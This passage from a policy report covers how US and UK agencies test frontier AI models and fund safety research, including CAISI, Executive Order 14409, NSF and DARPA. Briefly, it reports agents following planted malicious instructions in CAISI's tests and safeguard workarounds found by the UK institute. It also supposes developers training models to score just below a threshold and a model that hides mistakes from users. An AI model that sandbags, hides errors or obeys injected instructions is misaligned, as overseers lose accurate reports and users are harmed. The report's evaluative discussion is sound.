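NIST had already run a more trustworthy process. In 1997 it began an open competition to replace DES with an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Cryptographers submitted 21 algorithms, 15 met the initial criteria, and NIST announced five finalists in August 1999. Competitors had an incentive to look for flaws in each other's designs, and they could publish what they found. In October 2000, NIST chose a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The new standard allowed keys of up to 256 bits.

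NIST wrote in its history of DES that selecting a standard through open competition "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors." But NIST had run one good competition without requiring the same openness for its other standards, and a few years later it published Dual_EC.

An open competition also needs enough qualified people to enter it. NBS couldn't have held one in 1973, when its first call produced nothing usable. Publishing DES helped change that by giving academics a serious cipher to study, and a generation of them learned cryptography by trying to break it. In the 1970s, the NSA's near-monopoly on expertise was a good reason to consult it, but that reason was much weaker by 2006.

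### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's original approach to AI models was closer to the civilian tradition. In August 2024, under its first name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The companies took part voluntarily and could release a model whatever the testers found. The program had grown by June 2026, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and that the White House was pressing Meta to do the same.

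CAISI also published some of its results. With its British counterpart, it tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release in 2024 and published reports on both. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers planted in their tasks. This result measures AI behavior as this report defines it, and a company could use it when choosing a model for its own agents.

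The center has since had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired a new one and fired that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year.

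### Executive order 14409, step by step

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on June 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks. Section 3 covers testing AI models, and the table summarizes it from the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

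| Step | Who acts | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework, within 60 days | The Treasury; the Pentagon, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
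| Decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials |
| Give the government early access to a covered model | The developer, if it agrees | The government, which must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and use |
| Choose "trusted partners" who also get early access | The developer and the government together | Nobody specified |

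NIST appears only in the first row. Its director must be consulted about the benchmark's design but isn't listed for the decision about which models it covers. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

The wording does not make it entirely clear what the NSA's director decides. The agencies are to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes covered, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to particular models, or both.

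The government can get early access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. If a company planned to give the model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1, the government could start testing on September 1. The order doesn't set any interval between that limited release and the public release.

The section also does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. A developer can decline to ask whether its model is covered, decline to hand it over, or hand it over and release it on schedule despite a worrying result. Under a separate clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

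Ropes & Gray's client alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much institutional structure it creates. A company that sells to the government, or needs its help in choosing trusted partners, might reasonably worry about being the only one to refuse. Still, under the order as written, a high score can lead to nothing worse than a request for access.

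### What the public can find out

Eight days after Trump signed the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) covered a report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations of what leading models can do. In November the Associated Press described the center as having stopped publishing its research. That is a little too broad, because CAISI put its name to the incident practices in October. It still publishes advice for companies but no longer tells the public how particular models perform.

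The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

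Meanwhile, NIST was moving in the opposite direction with its AI Technology Evaluation, which Defense One covered at its launch in July. The planned leaderboard will show the public how well a model reads charts from quantum dot experiments, but not how well it breaks into computers.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on models had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so one of those calling for a stronger public tester was a company it would test. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber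 Director, whose head is one of the officials consulted under the order, sent the refusal in a letter.

CAISI's place in the government has also become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time it lost its new director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

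Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Others fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. As long as the results are secret, outsiders can't tell which of these is happening.

The administration has asked AI companies to oversee themselves. In September 2026, six of them signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

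In early December 2026, CAISI still appeared to have no permanent director, and the government did not appear to have published the framework or any results from the classified benchmark.

### Arguments about classified testing

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A realistic hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the test would reveal them to criminals. Attackers could also learn from a detailed report which model to use and what kind of target it handles best. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass them or, to avoid being covered, to score just below the threshold.

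The NSA is also well placed to write such a test. Its staff know how skilled government hackers work, and they can compare a model's performance with methods that civilian testers have never seen. CAISI would struggle to match that expertise on a budget of $10 million a year.

These reasons mostly justify hiding the tasks and the detailed results. They are much weaker grounds for hiding the definition of a covered model, the general kinds of skill the benchmark tests, or the list of participating companies. For many years, NIST has run evaluations that keep the test data hidden but publish the scores. Scores for hacking are more sensitive than scores for speech recognition, but anyone can try a model after its release and get a rough idea of its abilities, so the case for keeping an overall score secret weakens with time.

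The most detailed criticism is Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. In the terms introduced earlier, the NSA helps write the benchmark, sets the passing score and certifies the result. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. A hospital that is left out cannot find out why, while its competitor may have months to use a powerful tool to find flaws in its own systems.

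Under Liu's proposal, the benchmark could stay classified. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they already work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

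The subject of the test is also too narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Both are reasonable concerns for a security agency, but neither covers much of what people mean by AI safety. Because the threshold depends only on cyber capability, a model that is excellent at hacking and always asks before doing anything irreversible could become a covered frontier model, but one that is poor at hacking and hides its mistakes from users could not.

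One defense of starting with hacking is that it is relatively easy to score, since the model either gets into the test system or it doesn't. Deciding whether a model has deceived someone takes more judgment. CAISI's separate agreements may also allow it to test other behaviors, and the order doesn't stop the government from looking for them once it has access to a model. But the order doesn't require anyone to look. By this report's definition, hacking ability has become a priority in the government's testing program, while deception and failing to ask when unsure have not.

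### How far the encryption cases apply

DES is decent evidence for letting the NSA take part in civilian standards work. The agency knew things that academics would take more than a decade to publish, and critics were wrong to be suspicious of the S-boxes. An AI testing program that excluded the NSA might well miss dangers that the agency's staff would recognize.

But the NSA's expertise doesn't guarantee that its advice can be trusted, and its record is mixed. It helped produce both strong S-boxes and a short key in the same standard, and later supplied NIST with an algorithm that may have contained a deliberate backdoor. NIST's staff couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad, so the advisers in 2014 stressed independent expertise and the power to refuse. The 2026 order reverses the roles, so that NIST now gives advice that the NSA's director can reject.

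The current arrangement is also more secret than either encryption standard was. NBS published the full DES algorithm, so critics could calculate how long searching the keys would take. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem in Dual_EC by studying a public document. If the NSA's benchmark has a comparable flaw, such as tasks so easy that every model passes or so odd that a dangerous model fails, outside researchers won't be able to study it unless the government grants access.

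In other ways, the comparison overstates the risks of AI testing. A back door in a random number generator exposes everyone who uses it, whereas a bad benchmark misclassifies some models and can be corrected without replacing software in thousands of products. The NSA also has no obvious way to spy on people by choosing the wrong test questions. But because it breaks into foreign networks, it could find early access to the best hacking models very useful, and a low threshold would give it access to more of them. The conditions on how the government may use the models therefore matter a lot, and they are presumably in the unpublished framework.

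AES can't be copied directly either, because a test, unlike a cipher, often stops being secure once it is published. But the principle behind DES and AES, which is to publish the method and keep only the key secret, carries over fairly well. For a hacking benchmark, the individual tasks would be the key. The government could publish how it decides which models are covered, how it sets the threshold and who checks the scoring, and still keep every task classified. I expect this would answer most of the security argument, although officials might have to delay some results or report them less precisely.

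### Britain's institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and publishes many of its findings. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to ABC News, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, reported that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time on average, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Legislators can use these figures to see how quickly the danger is growing, without criminals gaining much from them. The US government now treats this subject as classified, but the report shows that at least some useful results about hacking can be public.

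The British design also has weaknesses. Companies give the institute access voluntarily and could give it less if its reports embarrassed them. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers could order it to stop publishing, much as the Trump administration reportedly did with CAISI.

A published agenda can still be narrow. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who care about bias lost a possible ally in government, but they knew about the decision and could object or run the tests themselves. Researchers in the United States can't do the same for the NSA's benchmark, because they don't know which hacking skills it leaves out.

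## How grant agencies choose which AI safety research to pay for

University researchers could study many of the behaviors that the NSA's benchmark leaves out if they had funding, which in the United States most often comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF decides which questions many academics can afford to work on for the next few years, although it doesn't test AI models and has no authority over the companies that make them.

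### From a budget request to a grant

Suppose a professor wants to study how an AI agent can tell when to stop and ask a person. The funding for her project starts with the president's budget request. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF by more than half, to $3.9 billion, but keeping AI research at about $655 million. Congress rejected the overall cut and gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to Granted (2026), a company that sells grant-writing software. Congress appropriates this money in a few large accounts and rarely names a topic as narrow as the professor's, so NSF has plenty of freedom to decide how to divide it.

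NSF staff spend some of the money through calls for proposals on particular topics. Writing the call has the most influence on the agenda, because whoever writes it decides which proposals are on topic, and NSF returns the others without review. A professor could also apply to one of NSF's general computer science programs, where she would compete with people who study databases or computer graphics.

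Outside researchers rate each proposal from "poor" to "excellent" and usually meet as a panel to compare them. They can block a proposal, but they can only choose among those submitted. NSF asks them to judge intellectual merit (how much the project could advance knowledge) and broader impacts (how it could benefit society). In a survey for the National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96% of respondents found the intellectual merit criterion clear, but only 53% said the same of broader impacts. This lack of clarity may put safety research at a disadvantage, since much of its value lies in preventing harm.

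The panel's ratings don't bind the program officer, who can pass over a highly rated proposal to fund a riskier idea or a neglected topic. A division director normally has to approve the choice. For early, speculative work, the officer can recommend up to $300,000 without outside review. Many program officers are professors on temporary leave, so the agency's interest in a topic may end when one of them returns to their university.

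An executive order that President Trump signed in August 2025 also requires senior political appointees to check that new funding calls and awards are consistent with the agency's priorities. The appointees may not simply approve whatever the reviewers recommend.

Once the professor has her grant, she is fairly free, because she has promised to do research rather than deliver a working product and can change her methods if the first ones fail. She usually has to compete for another grant to continue after this one ends. NSF can also terminate a grant early, though it rarely did so before 2025.

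### What review scores predict

Most large studies of grant review use data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research and gives proposals numerical scores. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for the applicant's past record, career stage and institution, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents from the grant. This suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' records alone.

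All of these grants had won funding, however, so we can't tell from the study whether the rejected proposals were worse. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2016 and found that among proposals in the top fifth, scores poorly predicted which projects would be productive. This is a serious limitation because agencies with little money have to choose among proposals in that range.

An older experiment tested NSF itself. In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published the results of sending 150 NSF proposals to a second set of reviewers. For about a quarter of the proposals, the new reviews would have reversed the decision. Averaging more reviews reduces this kind of luck. If each rating contains an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ ratings has an error of

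$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Going from three reviewers to two therefore multiplies the error by $\sqrt{3/2}$, an increase of about 22%. Physics Today (2026) reported that NSF lowered its minimum from three reviewers to two in December 2025. In some cases, only one of the two has to come from outside the agency.

Program officers may correct reviewers' mistakes or add their own. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (2020), by Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness, examines an NIH fellowship for young scientists in which staff sometimes funded applicants with worse review scores over those with better ones. The scores predicted who would become an independent researcher better than the staff's choices did, which is evidence against the idea that experienced officials can spot talent that reviewers miss.

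A funder that wants work on a new topic also has to persuade people to change what they do. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied NIH calls for research on specific topics. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of a call, then looked at how the money on offer affected who applied. Larger sums attracted scientists from further away, but even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money. (The scientists who pursued these grants also seemed to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.)

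These findings apply only partly to AI. Changing topics could be much easier for a computer scientist, who may need only a few months of reading, than for a biologist, who may need new equipment, new animals and new approvals. Researchers' rapid move to deep learning after 2012 suggests that it is. However, some safety experiments require access to the internals of a frontier model, which an ordinary grant can't buy.

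Citations are also a questionable measure of safety research. The professor's paper could collect 1,000 citations without any company using her method, and a company that did use it might never cite her. Ginther and Heggeness also studied the choice of people, not topics. A program officer who is bad at guessing which young scientist will succeed may still be the only person who can fund a subject that panels keep ranking just below the funding cutoff.

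### The Lighthill report

A funder can also turn against a whole field. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council received a growing number of applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to report on the field as an outsider. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy writes in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the council wanted help deciding on these applications. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid dynamics and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found an expense estimate showing that Lighthill worked on the report for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

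The *Lighthill Report* (1973) approved of automation for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters, and of computer models of the brain. Lighthill objected to the research that was supposed to connect these two subjects and make AI a single field. He called this research "Building Robots", though it also included programs that played games or solved puzzles. He thought it had produced the greatest disappointments and had the weakest justification.

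Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has to choose among ten options at every step, there are $10^n$ possible sequences of $n$ steps. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further, so better hardware hardly helps. Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one problem. His best example of success was a program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their mass, after its makers had studied the chemistry with extreme care.

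Lighthill was right to doubt the scientists who wrote to him in 1972 that all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s, but he was much less accurate about where the limits were. He called large spending on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted" in the same year that Fred Jelinek joined IBM's speech group and began the statistical work that eventually succeeded. Later systems got around the combinatorial explosion by learning from data which options were worth considering, and they used far more general methods than Lighthill thought possible.

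The report did the most damage at the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie's group had built a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Jim Howe, who led one of the university's other AI groups, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that it caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics for a decade. In 1974 the university merged most of its AI groups into one department and moved Michie to a separate unit. The council did not attempt another major AI effort until 1982. Alvey, a national computing program, followed in 1983 and helped the Edinburgh department grow from four academic staff to 15.

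Historians are more cautious about how much the report caused. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite strong. Howe writes that the council commissioned the review because it had heard about bitter disagreements among Edinburgh's senior researchers. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, saying the review was meant to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the report partly served to carry out a decision that officials already favored.

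Haigh also doubts that the report caused an international collapse. In 1973 the US Congress barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, which is a simpler explanation for cuts at American laboratories. Membership of the AI group of the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than money, so this doesn't rule out a funding shortage at the leading laboratories. But the growth is hard to reconcile with the popular story that the report nearly killed the field.

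The council at least left a good record, publishing Lighthill's argument together with four responses, including an angry one from Michie. Another respondent, the computer scientist Roger Needham, basically agreed with Lighthill. In 1982 Needham coauthored a paper recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's AI staff and facilities.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a program dedicated to AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It issued the call for proposals, worth $20 million over two years, with two linked American philanthropies, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving).

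NSF named the behaviors that worried it, including prediction errors, crashes, and "silent failures" such as reporting too much confidence in unfamiliar situations or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last phrase describes a central worry of AI safety researchers, that a capable system will pursue the wrong goal. NSF also invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

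All applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system and why it mattered. They also had to state the conditions under which the system would be safe, provide a technique for checking how safe it was, and validate that technique. NSF returned any proposal without separate sections on these points. By this report's definition, safety had entered the institution, because nobody could win funding without addressing it.

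NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks. Without this rule, many researchers could have relabeled their existing work as safety research. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

The call's requirements for realism were looser. Applicants could use "sub-scale" systems, so the professor could have studied her question with a small simulated robot. Only the larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF said it would consider the program a success if future developers could explain why their systems were safe and support their explanations with rigorous evidence.

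For each of the two years, NSF planned up to five grants of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a total of up to $10 million. In the first round, it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. ExecutiveGov's examples include "safety-aware" learning algorithms and two projects on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of this work is closer to robotics than to chatbots, although a Harvard and Princeton project dealt with the theory of generative AI safety. The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

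### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched a larger program, the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. The project's partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which resembles DARPA. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

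The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how people can stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems try to take them, and how people can design systems that don't try in the first place. An agent that deletes someone's folder without asking doesn't endanger collective security, so the professor would have to argue that her work also applies to more dangerous mistakes.

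The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and its staff helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed these proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

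About one in eight applicants reached the second stage, and 59% of those won grants. Roughly 700 of the about 740 rejections therefore came before the in-depth expert review, so the institute's initial screening probably affected the results more than the reviewers did.

The winners come from an unusually wide range of fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems and what happens if a system deliberately forgets things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. An NSF panel of computer scientists might have struggled to compare these projects.

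The program's total budget had reached £27 million by February 2026, an average of £450,000 per project. The UK AI Security Institute said then that it would open another round in the summer. *The Alignment Project*, a later notice from the institute, describes a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

### What private co-funders get

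Private funders paid for a substantial part of both programs. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million for the NSF program, a quarter of the planned total. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or 21%, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

A donor can gain a lot of influence by paying part of the cost of a public program. Open Philanthropy already funded researchers who worry about advanced AI. By paying a quarter of the cost of a National Science Foundation (NSF) program, it could help direct the other three-quarters to the same concern, and NSF's involvement made the subject more respectable among academics. This was probably good for AI safety, which few government programs covered in 2023. But a philanthropy with a different concern could do the same without taxpayers having a vote on the choice.

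The program's donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could influence its topic. But NSF barred their employees from taking part in proposals in any way, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

The British arrangement has more ties between advisers, funders and grantees. The UK government named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as a member of the project's advisory board, and LawZero, which Bengio founded, received one of the grants. Zico Kolter is on both the advisory board and the board of OpenAI, one of the funders. Few people know this subject well, and a rule against every such connection would exclude many of the best advisers. Still, the institute did not explain in its award announcement how it handled these connections, though it could have.

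Companies also offer things that governments can't easily buy. Amazon and Anthropic gave the project's researchers computing resources for experiments too expensive for most universities. Researchers who depend on a company's model may be reluctant to embarrass that company, though there is no public evidence that this has happened in the Alignment Project. The more likely problem is that company funding influences which subjects get studied. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to pay for methods that make its models more controllable, but much less reason to pay for research on whether companies should build such models at all, or on how regulators could hold them liable.

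Some people would prefer companies to pay for all of this research, since they create the risk. A tax or compulsory levy could achieve that without giving the companies a say in which research is funded. Voluntary donations are easier to arrange, but the donors can stop at any time.

### The 2025 terminations

Governments can also stop funding research. On April 18, 2025, NSF published its priorities and began terminating grants that didn't fit them. It said it would no longer support research on combating "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation" (true information used to mislead or harm) if that research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. It also ended awards on diversity, equity and inclusion. The Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team, announced the same day that NSF had canceled 402 grants worth $233 million. The total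 eventually reached 1,752, according to Granted. Only a small minority of these grants appear to have been on misinformation.

NSF relied on a clause in federal grant rules that lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its goals or priorities. In the past, agencies mostly applied new priorities to new grants. Here NSF applied them to projects that had already passed peer review, including many half-finished experiments.

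Elected governments have a right to choose what public money pays for, and NSF had funded some tools meant to help people identify and respond to false claims online. Someone who thinks the government shouldn't help decide which posts are true could reasonably object to those grants. But the word "misinformation" also covers research that measures how often a chatbot invents court cases, which tests a product and doesn't restrict anybody's speech. The wording of the administration's policy allows for that distinction, but a cautious applicant would probably avoid the word, perhaps by calling the same project a study of "reliability".

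Courts were divided on whether to restore research grants. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. NSF later suspended roughly 300 grants at the university's Los Angeles campus, and Lin ruled in August that the suspensions violated her order. Also in August, Judge John Cronan in New York refused to restore grants for 16 states. In September, Judge Jia Cobb in Washington turned down a similar request from unions and nonprofits.

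The main disagreement was about which court should hear the cases. In August 2025, in a dispute over NIH grants, the Supreme Court ruled that claims for money from terminated awards probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money, but it generally can't order an agency to restart a research project. Even a researcher who wins there may get paid long after the students have left and the data is out of date.

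### Fewer staff and broader calls

NSF also has fewer people to run its programs. Granted's *NSF Cuts Grant Solicitations in Half and Overhauls Peer Review* puts the agency's staff at about 1,300, down from roughly 2,000 in 2024. In its memo reducing the number of reviewers, NSF cited the smaller staff and the backlog of unreviewed proposals left by a 43-day government shutdown. It wanted program officers to make decisions faster, but one of them told *Science* that the changes were "like a stick in the spokes of merit review".

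With fewer outside opinions, program officers have more discretion. The National Science Board's 2025 report had recommended giving NSF program directors as much power as possible over decisions. If the NIH fellowship study is a good guide, more discretion could lower the average quality of what NSF funds. It could also help an officer who wants to support an unpopular topic.

But NSF's leaders are also taking more control. NSF announced that the Board wants the agency to choose its awards as a single portfolio that matches "national priorities". According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the agency plans to issue fewer and broader calls and to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months. Broad calls are cheaper to run and leave researchers more room to propose their own ideas, but they also make a program like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems less likely. In a general AI call, NSF would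 have no particular reason to reject a project that improves accuracy and only briefly mentions safety.

Under this system, a safety topic is most likely to be funded when the White House names it as a priority. The AI Action Plan named the three topics that later became the subject of AI Forge. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes them as interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness against attacks. NSF's first response, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, instead promised new research institutes, a partnership on large language models for science, more computing for researchers, and testbeds for evaluating AI systems. Only the testbeds had an obvious connection to safety.

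### How the sums compare

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, or about $5.6 million an hour. The table shows how long the public programs' budgets would last at that rate.

| Program | Budget | Time at Alphabet's 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, both years | $20 million | 3.6 hours |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 6.4 hours |
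| Open AI models for science, from NSF and Nvidia | $152 million | 27 hours |
| All NSF research on AI, 2026 request | $655 million | 4.9 days |

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Alphabet's figure includes everything from phones to self-driving cars, and the company doesn't say how much goes to AI safety. The comparison still gives an idea of which experiments academics can afford. The largest grant in the NSF safety program was $1.5 million over four years, or $375,000 a year. That might pay for a few doctoral students, part of a professor's salary and some computing, but not for training anything close to a frontier model.

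Small grants can still pay for important work. The *Gender Shades* study of face analysis needed photographs and access to three companies' products, but no supercomputer. Researchers can test in much the same way whether an agent asks before deleting a folder. Studying the inside of models is harder from a university, because the leading companies don't release their best ones. The NSF and Nvidia project could help, because the Allen Institute for AI will build its models in the open for anyone to study. Nvidia is paying slightly more than half the cost.

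## How DARPA program managers choose problems and measures

A DARPA program manager decides what the problem is and then looks for people to solve it, whereas an NSF program officer chooses among proposals that researchers send in. DARPA has roughly 100 program managers, mostly scientists and engineers who come from universities, companies or the military and stay for three to five years. Each can start perhaps one or two large programs in that time, so DARPA tends to fund work on an AI behavior when someone who cares about it becomes a program manager.

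### From an idea to a user

Suppose a new manager wants AI agents that know when to stop and ask a person. She spends her first months visiting laboratories and holding workshops, and she may pay for a small exploratory study. Outsiders can approach her too. In 2016, DARPA's *Commitment to small businesses* advised companies to email a suitable manager before submitting anything.

To get money for a full program, she has to answer eight questions from George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The agency applies them to every proposed program, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. Slightly reworded, they are:

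1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what changes if you succeed?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

The question about exams is probably the hardest for a safety topic. The manager has to turn a behavior such as "asks when unsure" into something a test team can score, and a worry that nobody knows how to score is hard to turn into a program. The question about risks is mostly about whether the technology will fail, and none of the eight questions covers who might get hurt if it works. ARPA-H, a newer agency that applies the DARPA model to health, added a question about how people might misuse a program. In practice, managers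 have some slack. The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0* quotes the former manager Steven Buchsbaum, who calls the list a "useful conversation starter".

The program manager then pitches the program to the head of her office and DARPA's director, who decide without a vote from a panel of outside scientists. If they approve, she writes a public call that sets out the tasks, phases and targets. Reviewers, mostly government employees, compare each proposal with the published criteria instead of ranking the proposals against one another, and their opinions don't bind her.

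Once the teams are at work, the program manager meets them regularly and can change what they do. *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, describes a "portfolio policy" in which DARPA funds several ideas at once to learn which ones work, and the manager may bring rival teams together to share their findings. At the end of a phase, she can drop a team. Even if everything goes well, she still needs a user, such as the Army, to pay for turning the result into a working product.

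| Stage | What the manager's judgment decides | Who can stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The topic and the argument for it | Her office head and DARPA's director |
| Public call | Tasks, phases and targets | Her office head |
| Selection | Which proposals to recommend, whatever the reviewers thought | A senior official in her office |
| Work under way | New tasks, shifts of money, cuts | Her superiors, and the terms of the contracts |
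| Transfer | Whom to approach and what to show them | The intended user, who can decline |

The program manager's individual judgment matters most in the first two rows. The manager defines the problem and what counts as solving it before companies and universities see the call for proposals.

### Studies of program managers' discretion

In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), Erica Fuchs used interviews and archives to study how managers in DARPA's microelectronics office used this freedom from the early 1990s to 2008. According to Fuchs, they guided research without leaving its direction to the market or simply picking a winning technology from above. They talked constantly with researchers, noticed ideas that several groups were reaching separately, and matched those ideas to military needs. Then they introduced people who hadn't been working together and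 funded competing approaches.

This is a case study of one office in a field where DARPA had long experience, so it is better evidence of how the model can work than of how often it does. It also suggests that a manager's contacts limit the agenda. If nobody she talks to works on deceptive AI, she is unlikely to notice that theme emerging.

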